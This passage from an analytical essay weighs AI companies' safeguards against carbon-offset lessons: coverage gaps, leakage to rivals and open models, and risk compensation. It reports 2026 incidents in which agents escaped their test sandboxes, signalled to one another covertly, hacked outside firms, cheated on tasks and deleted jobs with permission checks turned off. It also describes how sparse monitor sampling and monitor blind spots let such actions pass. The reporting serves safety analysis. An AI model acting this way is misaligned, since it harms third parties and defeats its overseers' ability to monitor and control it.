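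Anthropic still raised its rating for February. It had called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and now says it was "low". The main reason for concern is that, as Anthropic wrote, the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right concern. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would now think it quite likely that they had found a way around them without needing a jailbreak.

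Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, including the embarrassing detail of how easily an attacker could have been hired. It said it published the information partly to prompt other developers to look for the same fault. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but the lack of such reports is not evidence that rivals' filters run everywhere.

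### What a small gap does to the estimate

The formula used so far, R = G(1 − e), assumes that the safeguards are always on. Let c be coverage, the share of a model's use on which they are on. If attackers are spread evenly over that use, the residual risk is:

R = G(1 − ce)

In the earlier example, filters that stopped 98% of the harm reduced a gross risk of 5 to a residual risk of 0.10. If the filters covered only 99% of the traffic, the residual risk would be 0.149, almost 50% higher.

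However, attackers may not be spread evenly across the traffic. Suppose filters cover 99.9% of traffic, but 5% of attackers reach the unfiltered traffic. The company would calculate a residual risk of about 0.105 from its traffic figures, when the true figure is 0.345. A company could also overestimate the risk if it switches off filters only for customers it has vetted well, because their traffic may be safer than the rest. To estimate the risk, a company needs to know who can reach the unfiltered traffic and whether they could find out that it is unfiltered. Anthropic knew neither of these things about its contractors, because it didn't know that any traffic was unfiltered.

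Coverage also varies widely among the monitors for misbehaviour by models used inside the company. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor reads all the extended reasoning from the most common agent software. Another checks 25% of the potentially significant tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic involving tool use. At 0.2%, a model could take about 350 actions before there was an even chance that the monitor had checked any of them. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating happened in traffic sampled at this lower rate.

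Some AI use at Anthropic was not monitored at all. One employee whose use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of these agents only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal agentic use of its most advanced models, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

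### Faults, gaps, loosening and theft

A safeguard can lapse in several ways, and they differ most in how much a company can repair afterwards.

| Lapse | Example | What the company can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault: the safeguard breaks where it should be running | A bug weakened Fable 5's defence against copying on one platform for a few days | Fix the bug | Anything users extracted in those days |
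| Gap in coverage: the safeguard never runs on some of the traffic | The human-feedback platforms | Switch it on and search old transcripts | Help that users already received |
| Deliberate loosening: the company narrows the safeguard | Fable 5's biology classifier | Tighten it again | Help that users received in the meantime |
| Loss of control over the weights | Theft or publication | Protect the next model | The loss itself |

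Faults tend to be short because something visibly stops working, but gaps can last much longer because nothing changes on the day they begin. Anthropic also had a breach on the same feedback platforms, where a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers for roughly two weeks. After an outsider tipped it off, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

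Deliberate loosening is different because the company knows about it and has usually weighed the drawbacks. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Its reason was that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and it did not yet have a filter that could separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a narrower filter, described in its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In the company's tests, the new filter passed about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model.

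The change lets people ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the filter. Anthropic says it checked that the filter still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm.

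Anthropic describes the questions it blocked needlessly as a "safety margin". This is a little like California's reserve, since the company gives up something useful in case it has misjudged the danger. Reducing the margin need not raise the risk if the filter has become better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones, as Anthropic says it has. But the 85% figure measures convenience, and the announcement gives no matching figure for dangerous requests. If the old filter missed 1% of them and the new one misses 2%, twice as many get through, and users would notice only that the model had become more helpful. Without those rates from Anthropic, readers cannot tell whether the August change raised the risk as well as reducing what the filter blocks.

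Stolen or published weights are the hardest case, because classifiers, logs and account bans run on the company's computers and don't cover copies run elsewhere. The company can't see how those copies are used or update them. Refusal training remains in the weights, but more training can remove it. Anthropic does this itself to test for dangerous abilities. It lightly retrained a version of Opus 4.6 that almost never refused requests, and usually didn't refuse even when instructed to.

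In February, Anthropic thought it unlikely that a thief would make a version without safeguards widely available, partly because the thief would have to do so without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. Shutting it down may work against a single website, but it does little once people have downloaded the file, because each of them can copy it again. A company that publishes its model's weights is in the same position from the first day. It can't add a filter to the copies already in use, even if it later learns that the model is dangerous in ways it didn't know about.

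Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a requirement that two people approve access. In the public version of its August report, it withholds caveats on six of them. Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes the other ways of getting access to the model's abilities. Better classifiers could therefore make theft more likely, and they would not work against anyone who had a stolen copy.

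### Would the reporting rule have caught the gap?

Anthropic's scaling policy requires the company either to keep its safeguards as described in its Risk Reports or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. The company should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Each new report must cover temporary deviations too and explain how they affected the overall level of risk.

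The rule suits deliberate loosening, because the people who narrow a filter know they have done it. Even then, the assessment can come late. Anthropic announced the new biology filter on 7 August and published its Risk Report a week later, but that report covered events only up to 15 July. The policy would have allowed Anthropic to leave any assessment of the change to the next report, three to six months later.

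The rule would not have caught the gap on the feedback platforms. The classifiers there were off before the February report and stayed off after it, so the description was wrong from the start, and comparing each month's practice with the last would have shown no deviation. The rule doesn't require anyone to test whether a description is true, though a few test prompts sent through the platforms would have shown that the classifiers were off. Anthropic did say in February that it periodically listed the places where its models ran and checked that the safeguards were available in each. That check should have exposed the gap, but the company had not considered the feedback platforms a source of risk.

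Once Anthropic knew about the gap, the rule gave it a reason to publish, and it also corrected the old rating, which it didn't have to do. But it didn't publish its account until mid-August, although the classifiers were running by April. The policy calls for a separate analysis between reports when a significantly more capable model appears, but not when a safeguard is found to have failed. The delay made little difference to Anthropic's own users because the gap was closed, but it could have mattered at another company with the same fault, unless Anthropic had warned its rivals privately.

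About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time without learning whether the classifiers were on.

California's forests are easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's feedback platforms were. A landowner has up to 23 months after a fire to survey the damage and report it, but Badgley and colleagues did not have to wait for those reports, because satellites had already recorded the burned areas and anyone could download the maps. A contractor on Anthropic's platforms who got an answer that the classifiers should have blocked might have guessed that something was wrong, but only Anthropic could have found out that the problem affected 50,000 people.

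## Does the risk move to other developers or settings?

Even if a safeguard operates everywhere a company claims credit for it, it may do little to reduce overall risk if the harm happens elsewhere instead. Economists have measured this kind of displacement in forestry. Around 1990 the US government sharply cut logging in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, largely to protect the northern spotted owl. People still wanted lumber, so its price rose and other landowners felled more trees. Wear and Murray (2004), in *Federal Timber Restrictions, Interregional Spillovers, and the Impact on US Softwood Markets*, estimated that logging on other land in the region replaced about 43% of the lost timber. The figure rose to 58% when they included the rest of the United States, and to 84% when they also included Canada.

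Carbon schemes deduct an estimate of this leakage from the credits they issue. A project can check from the owner's records whether the same owner has moved logging to other land. Nobody can trace the trees that strangers cut because the price went up, so schemes often deduct a standard percentage instead. California's forest programme deducts 20% of the reduction in harvest. Suppose a project avoids 100 tons of emissions by logging less, and the true leakage is 84%. It has kept 16 tons out of the atmosphere but can sell 80 credits. (Timber is only a rough guide to carbon, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.)

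In the timber study, the estimate of leakage almost doubled as the boundary widened, even though the protected forests were the same. An AI company also has to choose a boundary. It can count only the harm from its public product, add the harm its models cause in training and testing, or estimate how the total risk changes once users and rivals have responded.

### Fewer safeguards behind the scenes

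Companies build their strongest safeguards around the public product. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a model for general access to pass intensive red-teaming, but required only access controls and monitoring for internal use, safety testing and release to trusted users. These settings get lighter safeguards because staff are fewer and better known than the public, and because testers have to switch the filters off to find out what a model can do. But several incidents in 2026 showed that models can do real damage in these settings without any malicious user.

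The largest incident began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents in training runs that May found flaws in a shared software service. They used the service to leave one another messages and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. In July the company was testing how well several models could break into software, with fewer safeguards than on its public products. Agents stuck on their tasks looked for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and credentials. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and took control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

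A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. Many were working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept attacking because they mistakenly believed the test would also check how they had found it.

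OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the later security response did not know how important these findings were. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. An alert finally exposed the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

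The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) hacking tests that month, described earlier, also went wrong, but no agent escaped, because AISI had chosen to allow internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. Staff found the problem through a security alert about unusual data leaving the system and shut down all the runs within an hour. By then, the attempt to plant malicious code had failed because the software's maintainer had rejected the code.

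Anthropic's review of its old records at first found three cases in which Claude models had got into real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Casar (2026), a US congressman who wrote to Anthropic about the incidents, pointed out that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the review had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

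| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Internal training and hacking tests | Government hacking tests | Hacking tests built by an outside partner |
| Internet access | Restricted, but agents got round the restrictions | Allowed | Open by mistake |
| What exposed the problem | A security alert, after missed warnings | A security alert | A search of old transcripts |
| Time from first attack on outsiders to discovery | About 10 days | Up to 3 days | About 7 months for the earliest |
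| Main changes | Stronger isolation; monitoring of all training and tests with tools for its more capable models; staff must pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Tighter network controls; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable | A live classifier that blocks escape attempts; rules for outside testers on isolation, explicit limits, solvable tasks and live monitoring |

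AISI has also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### How much the setting mattered

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would attack infrastructure while attempting the same tasks. The instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. If that ratio held more widely, a company that ran one task in a hundred without those protections would roughly double its total risk. OpenAI also found that its monitors of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Those monitors covered most of the company's internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not the tests during which the break-in happened.

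Anthropic's results are more mixed. Fable 5's public classifiers would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. But new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst one, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The monitor concluded that nobody was in danger because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Casar objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims about its public safeguards without the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR wide access to the other transcripts.

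Monitoring everything takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models. A company under pressure to save computing power will be tempted not to monitor whatever seems least risky, and until July 2026 that included tests.

A company also cannot assume that newer models will behave better when the filters are off. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

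These incidents differ somewhat from leakage such as displaced logging, because public filters did not drive OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The attack would have happened even if ChatGPT had had no filters. The incidents are more like a factory measuring the smoke from its chimney while ignoring a leaking tank in the yard. Public safeguards are still connected to the internal risk, because companies run models without safeguards partly to work out which ones the public version needs. Withholding a model from the public also leaves it running inside the company. OpenAI's research model never had a public user, so a decision not to release it could not have prevented the harm it did.

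### Blocked users and open models

Leakage between developers is closer to what happens with timber. A person whose request Fable 5 refuses can try a rival's model, or download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can run and modify. Let λ be the share of the blocked harm that happens anyway by such a route. A safeguard with effectiveness e on a model with gross risk G then reduces the risk to the world by:

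reduction = G × e × (1 − λ)

In the earlier example, safeguards that were 98% effective removed 4.9 of a gross risk of 5. If 40% of the blocked harm moved to other models, the world's risk would fall by only 2.94. The company could still truthfully report that its own residual risk was 0.10.

Nobody has measured λ, but it depends heavily on how good the alternatives are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, rated GLM-5.2's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

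Some observers think open models have already caught up with closed ones. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rates GLM-5.3, a later open model, as capable as Mythos 5, and calls it odd that Mythos 5 is available by invitation only while anyone can download GLM-5.3. Government test results don't support so strong a claim for open models in general. AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, another open model, trailed the leading US closed models at hacking.

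If the estimate of four to seven months is right, a filter on the best model mostly just delays attackers, who cannot easily get the same help elsewhere during that time. Afterwards λ rises, and how far depends on whether attackers can run the open model and know how to use it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open models are much cheaper to run and their safeguards easy to bypass, so neither cost nor filters will hold many people back. A delay of a few months can still be valuable in computer security, because defenders can use the leading model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good one. The delay is worth less if defenders are slow, and the shrinking gap between models gives them less time.

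This estimate covers only hacking, and the delay may differ in biology. Developers of open models can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is one of the few safeguards that remain after the weights are released. AISI tested this on open protein models and found it effective, but it may not last if someone trains the model further.

### Copying a rival's abilities

Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, can copy an ability without the original's filters, leaving the new owner to choose the safeguards. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology from them. A hundred accounts could collect 10,000 transcripts with only a hundred each, so a company may struggle to tell a copier from a group of ordinary customers.

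Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown users a summary of the model's reasoning, which gives anyone trying to copy the model less to learn from. Its other defence, rewriting the text between steps, applied only to Fable 5 as of the company's August report. In 2024 Anthropic removed protection against distillation from the security standard for its less capable models, reasoning that they had not yet reached harmful levels of ability. That was reasonable for those models, but someone who copied Fable 5 would gain much more capability.

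Distillation also weakens the comparison with forests, because a distilled model gets some of its ability from the model it copied, while the trees in the next valley were there before anyone protected the first tract. A developer who argues that a release adds little marginal risk because rivals already offer something similar may have helped to create those rivals. An assessment of the release should also count its effect on later models, much of which remains if a filter stops individual attackers but not copying.

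### When leakage becomes a reason to do less

If a government expects that protecting one forest will move logging to another, it might protect both or decide that protecting only one is pointless. Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2026, when it stopped promising to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level. It argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, the world may end up less safe.

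This argument requires an unusually high rate of leakage. In the timber study 84% of the logging moved, and the restrictions still prevented the other 16%. For a pause to increase the total risk, leakage has to exceed 100%, which is possible only if the pause makes matters worse elsewhere. Suppose rivals take up a share s of the work that the pausing developer gives up, and each unit of that work is k times as dangerous in their hands. Then:

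leakage = s × k

If rivals take up half the work, their work must be more than twice as dangerous per unit for the pause to increase total risk. If they take up nine-tenths, 12% more dangerous is enough. Losing the careful developer's safety research would lower both thresholds. Anthropic may be right that leakage would exceed 100%, but its policy doesn't estimate how much of the work rivals would take up or how much more dangerous that work would be.

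Anthropic replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on competitors. Two are the promises to delay described earlier. One applies when Anthropic is alone in front, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The other applies when all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk. The third commitment applies more widely. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

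GovAI first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but became more positive after studying it. Its main worry was that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that reports that the risk is too high and then goes ahead will alarm the public less than one that stops. But GovAI had never thought a pause was likely. It also accepted that the old policy discouraged honesty, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing protections, and GovAI thought the commitment to copy better safeguards could encourage companies to compete on safety.

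Every developer can reason as Anthropic does, believing that it is more careful than its rivals and that the world needs it at the frontier, but they can't all be the most careful. GovAI expects a version of this problem among the eleven other companies that have adopted safety frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. Some may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

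Suppose the risk to the world is 10 units if two developers both continue, 11 if one pauses alone, and 4 if both pause. A developer who expects the other to continue will do the same, so they can end up at 10 even though both would prefer 4. Conditional promises could solve this if each developer credibly promised to pause when the other did and each could check, because neither would then risk pausing alone. But if each waits for the other to go first, neither will pause. The old policy at least committed one company to move first, though its escape clause made that commitment less certain than it sounded.

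GovAI concludes that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and thinks Anthropic has done less than its own reasoning calls for. It also thinks Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, without falling far behind competitors. Anthropic has since moved some way towards GovAI's view. In August 2026 it called for a lawful and verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible", and some of its senior leaders signed a letter supporting greater coordination.

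Both companies have also paused some work without waiting for the other. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses were too short and partial to show what would happen if one company stopped for a year, but they show that a developer can take some precautions alone.

A longer conditional pause would depend on knowing what rivals are doing, including in settings outsiders can't see. Anthropic has promised to delay until it matches its rivals, but only if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has contained catastrophic risk. At the start of July 2026, OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing in its own research systems, and Anthropic did not know that its models had already attacked real companies during tests. Neither company could therefore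 have given the other reliable evidence that it had contained the risk.

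## Do safeguards lead developers to take larger risks?

The calculations so far have taken the new model as given, but safeguards may also affect which model a company builds. In the worked example, raising effectiveness from 90% to 98% would have cut the old model's residual risk from 0.10 to 0.02. Instead, the company used the whole improvement to offset the risk of a model with five times the gross risk, so residual risk stayed at 0.10.

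Safety measures may lead people to take larger risks for two reasons. In risk compensation, people do more of a risky act because a safety measure has made it less dangerous and given them less reason to avoid it. A driver with better brakes can take a bend faster at the same risk of a crash. In moral licensing, people feel permitted to do something bad because they have done something good, even if the good deed does nothing to reduce the harm. An employee who gives to charity may feel better about building a risky model, though the donation doesn't change the model.

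The difference matters when a developer learns that a safeguard doesn't work. A developer who was compensating should pull back, because the act again carries its full risk, while one who mainly wanted a clear conscience may carry on. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. John, Askell and Wilkinson observe that people who offset their flights typically believe that doing so makes an otherwise impermissible act permissible. Some may have calculated that the harm is gone, and others may simply feel that they have made up for it.

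### A developer who chooses how far to go

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through a simple model of the first mechanism. An AI system either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. People outside the company do an amount S of safety work. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable the system is and how widely people use it. The probability of survival is:

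P = e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it. If the world survives, the developer's payoff is C + k, and a catastrophe counts as zero. Here k is how much better the developer considers a world without the AI than a catastrophe. The expected payoff is:

P × (C + k) = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Extra capability raises the payoff if all goes well but makes that less likely. The developer does best where the two effects balance, which is at C = S − k, or at zero if S is smaller than k. Putting that choice back into the first formula gives the chance of survival:

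P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If k is zero, the chance of survival is 1/e, or about 37%, for any amount of safety work. When outsiders double S, the developer doubles C, and the chance of survival doesn't change. But a k of zero means that the developer thinks a world without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, which few people would say. A positive k is more ordinary, and in that case extra safety work lowers the chance of survival. Extra safety work raises the chance only if k is negative, meaning the developer prefers a catastrophe to having no AI.

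The table shows what happens when k is 1, first with no limit on C and then with a ceiling of 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no ceiling | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, ceiling of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

In the top row, the technology is so dangerous that the developer builds nothing, and everyone survives. A little safety work makes the project worth attempting. The post compares this with aviation: if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than today.

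The developer in the model is acting rationally. As S rises from 1 to 10, its expected payoff rises from 1 to about 4.1, even though the chance of survival falls from 100% to 41%. Other people face the same catastrophe but may receive much less of the benefit, so they could reasonably object to the developer's choice.

The result depends on the benefits of capability having no upper limit. If there is a limit, the developer eventually reaches it and gains nothing more from taking extra risk, so further safety improvements raise the chance of survival. The chance of survival then follows a U shape, falling at first and later rising, as in the last column. This also fits aviation, where safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight once planes were safe enough for wide use. Flying as recklessly as possible would save passengers a few minutes at most. Racing drivers are much further from their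 limit, because a little extra speed can win the race, and studies of NASCAR have found especially strong evidence of risk compensation.

The exact survival formula matters less than the fact that safety work reduces the risk of building highly capable systems. If the formula is P = 1 − C²/S and k is zero, the developer chooses capability C so that the chance of survival P is two-thirds, whatever the level of safety S. Safety work that protected only modest systems, without making a far more powerful one safe enough to attempt, would give developers less reason to take extra risk, and the post recommends looking for such work.

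Developers can also misjudge how safe they are. Suppose k is zero and the developer believes that safety work is twice as effective as it is. It will then choose twice as much capability and think the chance of survival is 37%, when it is actually 14%. Over-crediting a safeguard hid part of a model's risk in the earlier calculations, and here it also leads the developer to build a more dangerous model.

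Whether this applies to AI depends on how much developers are holding back. One commenter on the post argued that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", and saw little of it. If companies are already going as fast as they can, better safeguards cannot make them go faster. The post's author largely agreed that there is little restraint now, but expected restraint, and therefore compensation, to grow as systems became more dangerous and valuable. Competition may add to the problem. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* introduces a model of rival developers in which risk compensation is one reason a safety breakthrough might not make AI safer.

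### What drivers, households and companies did

The best-known evidence comes from cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment that the US government had begun to require in new cars in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without it. Peltzman compared actual deaths with a projection based on the trend in earlier years and found almost no overall reduction. Fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took more chances.

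Many later studies, including follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* acknowledges this but argues that it would be wrong to dismiss the effect, and guesses that compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit. Drivers would surely take more care if seat belts were illegal and a metal spike on the steering wheel pointed at their chests. They also need time to notice that their cars have become safer, so a study of the first few years might miss their response.

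A program at a California utility came closer to testing offsets. From 2007, Pacific Gas and Electric let customers offset all the emissions from their electricity for about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Harding and Rapson (2018), in *Does Absolution Promote Sin?*, compared the monthly electricity use of 748 households that joined with that of 13,449 that never did. Households that joined paid an average of $1.35 a month. Their electricity use rose by an average of 1.8% in the month they joined, and estimates for later months mostly lay between 1% and 3%. The effect seemed to fade in the long run, except among low-income households, whose use rose by 11.6%.

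Harding and Rapson think the simplest explanation is that offsetting caused the increase, but they can't rule out the reverse. A household that was about to buy an air conditioner might have joined because it felt guilty in advance.

They also show that the increase doesn't require moral licensing. Suppose someone worries enough about the climate that each kilowatt-hour feels two cents more expensive than it is. If an offset removes that worry for a quarter of a cent, electricity in effect becomes cheaper, and the person uses more. Licensing and relief from guilt would produce the same pattern, so the billing data can't distinguish them.

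The extra electricity these households used after buying carbon credits mattered far less than whether the credits were genuine. If a household uses 2% more electricity and only 16% of its credits are real, its net emissions still fall by about 14%. Pacific Gas and Electric's credits were reputed to be much more reliable than that.

Stolz and Probst (2025), in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, looked for a similar effect in 89 airlines, carmakers, and oil and gas companies, which accounted for about a quarter of all carbon credits retired in 2022. They compared how many credits each company retired with the change in its direct emissions over roughly five years and with the ambition of its climate targets, adjusting for size, industry and location. Neither comparison showed a significant link. Companies that retired more credits did not cut their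 emissions detectably more slowly than others, nor did they cut them detectably faster, as some industry reports had claimed. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and it relied on the companies' self-reported figures.

Most of these companies spent too little on credits for it to matter. Even the five largest buyers spent, on average, only about 1% as much on credits as on capital investment. Stolz and Probst found signs of a trade-off at the two largest, both airlines. Delta had set aside $1 billion over ten years for credits and for cutting its own emissions. It spent $284 million on credits in the first three years, which would leave only $16 million for cutting its own emissions in that period if it spread the budget evenly. EasyJet gave up large-scale offsetting and said it would put the money into reducing its own emissions instead.

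The lack of an average effect is therefore only mildly reassuring about AI. Airlines didn't need voluntary credits to fly, but a safeguard can determine whether a company may release a model. Shell, Eni and Inpex are a closer parallel because they can count credits towards their emission targets. Stolz and Probst warn that this could tempt companies to buy low-quality credits rather than cut emissions, though the long-run effect is still unclear.

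Evidence for moral licensing comes mostly from laboratory experiments. In a 2001 experiment by Monin and Miller, people who first had the chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to favour a man for a job afterwards. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg pooled 91 such comparisons in 2015 and found a modest average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. In 2019 Kuper and Bott corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and their estimates fell to between zero and just over half that size. Attempts to repeat individual experiments have had mixed results.

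Harding and Rapson describe a failed experiment that never appeared in a journal. One of them had helped a utility send 50,000 letters that used well-known psychological techniques to promote green electricity. Nobody signed up, and three people complained. The experiment tested persuasion rather than licensing, but leaving failed licensing experiments unpublished would make licensing look stronger than it is. The psychological research is too uncertain to show by itself that AI companies license themselves, so anyone making that charge needs evidence from the companies.

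### Release waits for the safeguards

AI companies' safety frameworks explicitly allow them to release more capable models once their safeguards are good enough, much as drivers might speed up once they have better brakes. OpenAI can sell a model with High capability once it judges the safeguards sufficient, and Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public when its filters were ready. If a framework set a fixed ceiling on residual risk, and the company always built the most capable model the ceiling allowed, better safeguards would lead to more capable models without reducing risk. That could still be worthwhile if the ceiling were low and the benefits large.

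Supporters of these policies wanted the link to work in the other direction, so that a developer who wants more C in the model above has to supply more S. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, meant it partly to force companies to do safety work on time. A company that has publicly said a certain model would be unsafe without certain protections has a strong reason to get them ready, because falling short would embarrass it.

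Karnofsky believes this worked for Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy. It also helped them get cooperation from people with other priorities, which they needed because the classifiers had to run cheaply inside the company's products, cloud partners had to use them too, and customers complained when they blocked harmless requests. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The policy also led to more work on security, but he worries that Anthropic concentrated on protecting the model weights at the expense of duller, more general improvements.

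The method worked badly when the target was out of reach. People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at the next level of capability, which the company's leaders thought a model might reach within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic. He says the urgency gave way to enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure.

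His solution is to set ambitious but achievable targets. This probably gets more work done, but if a company chooses its targets by what its staff can manage, meeting one shows only that they did what they planned. The model may still need more protection.

Karnofsky never counted on such policies to produce a long voluntary pause. In February 2026 he wrote that he did not expect such a policy to make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own.

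### OpenAI slows down

Six months later OpenAI partly contradicted him. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such abilities.

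On 18 August OpenAI described a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. Staff used the time to secure the research systems, test them against attacks and extend monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Many Astra jobs also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

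In this case, missing safeguards held back scaling, and the delay gave OpenAI a strong reason to build them quickly, much as Karnofsky had hoped. But the slowdown was limited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By 11 September, five weeks after the warning, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. Heavy use led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

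Later that month OpenAI paused training again, after its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

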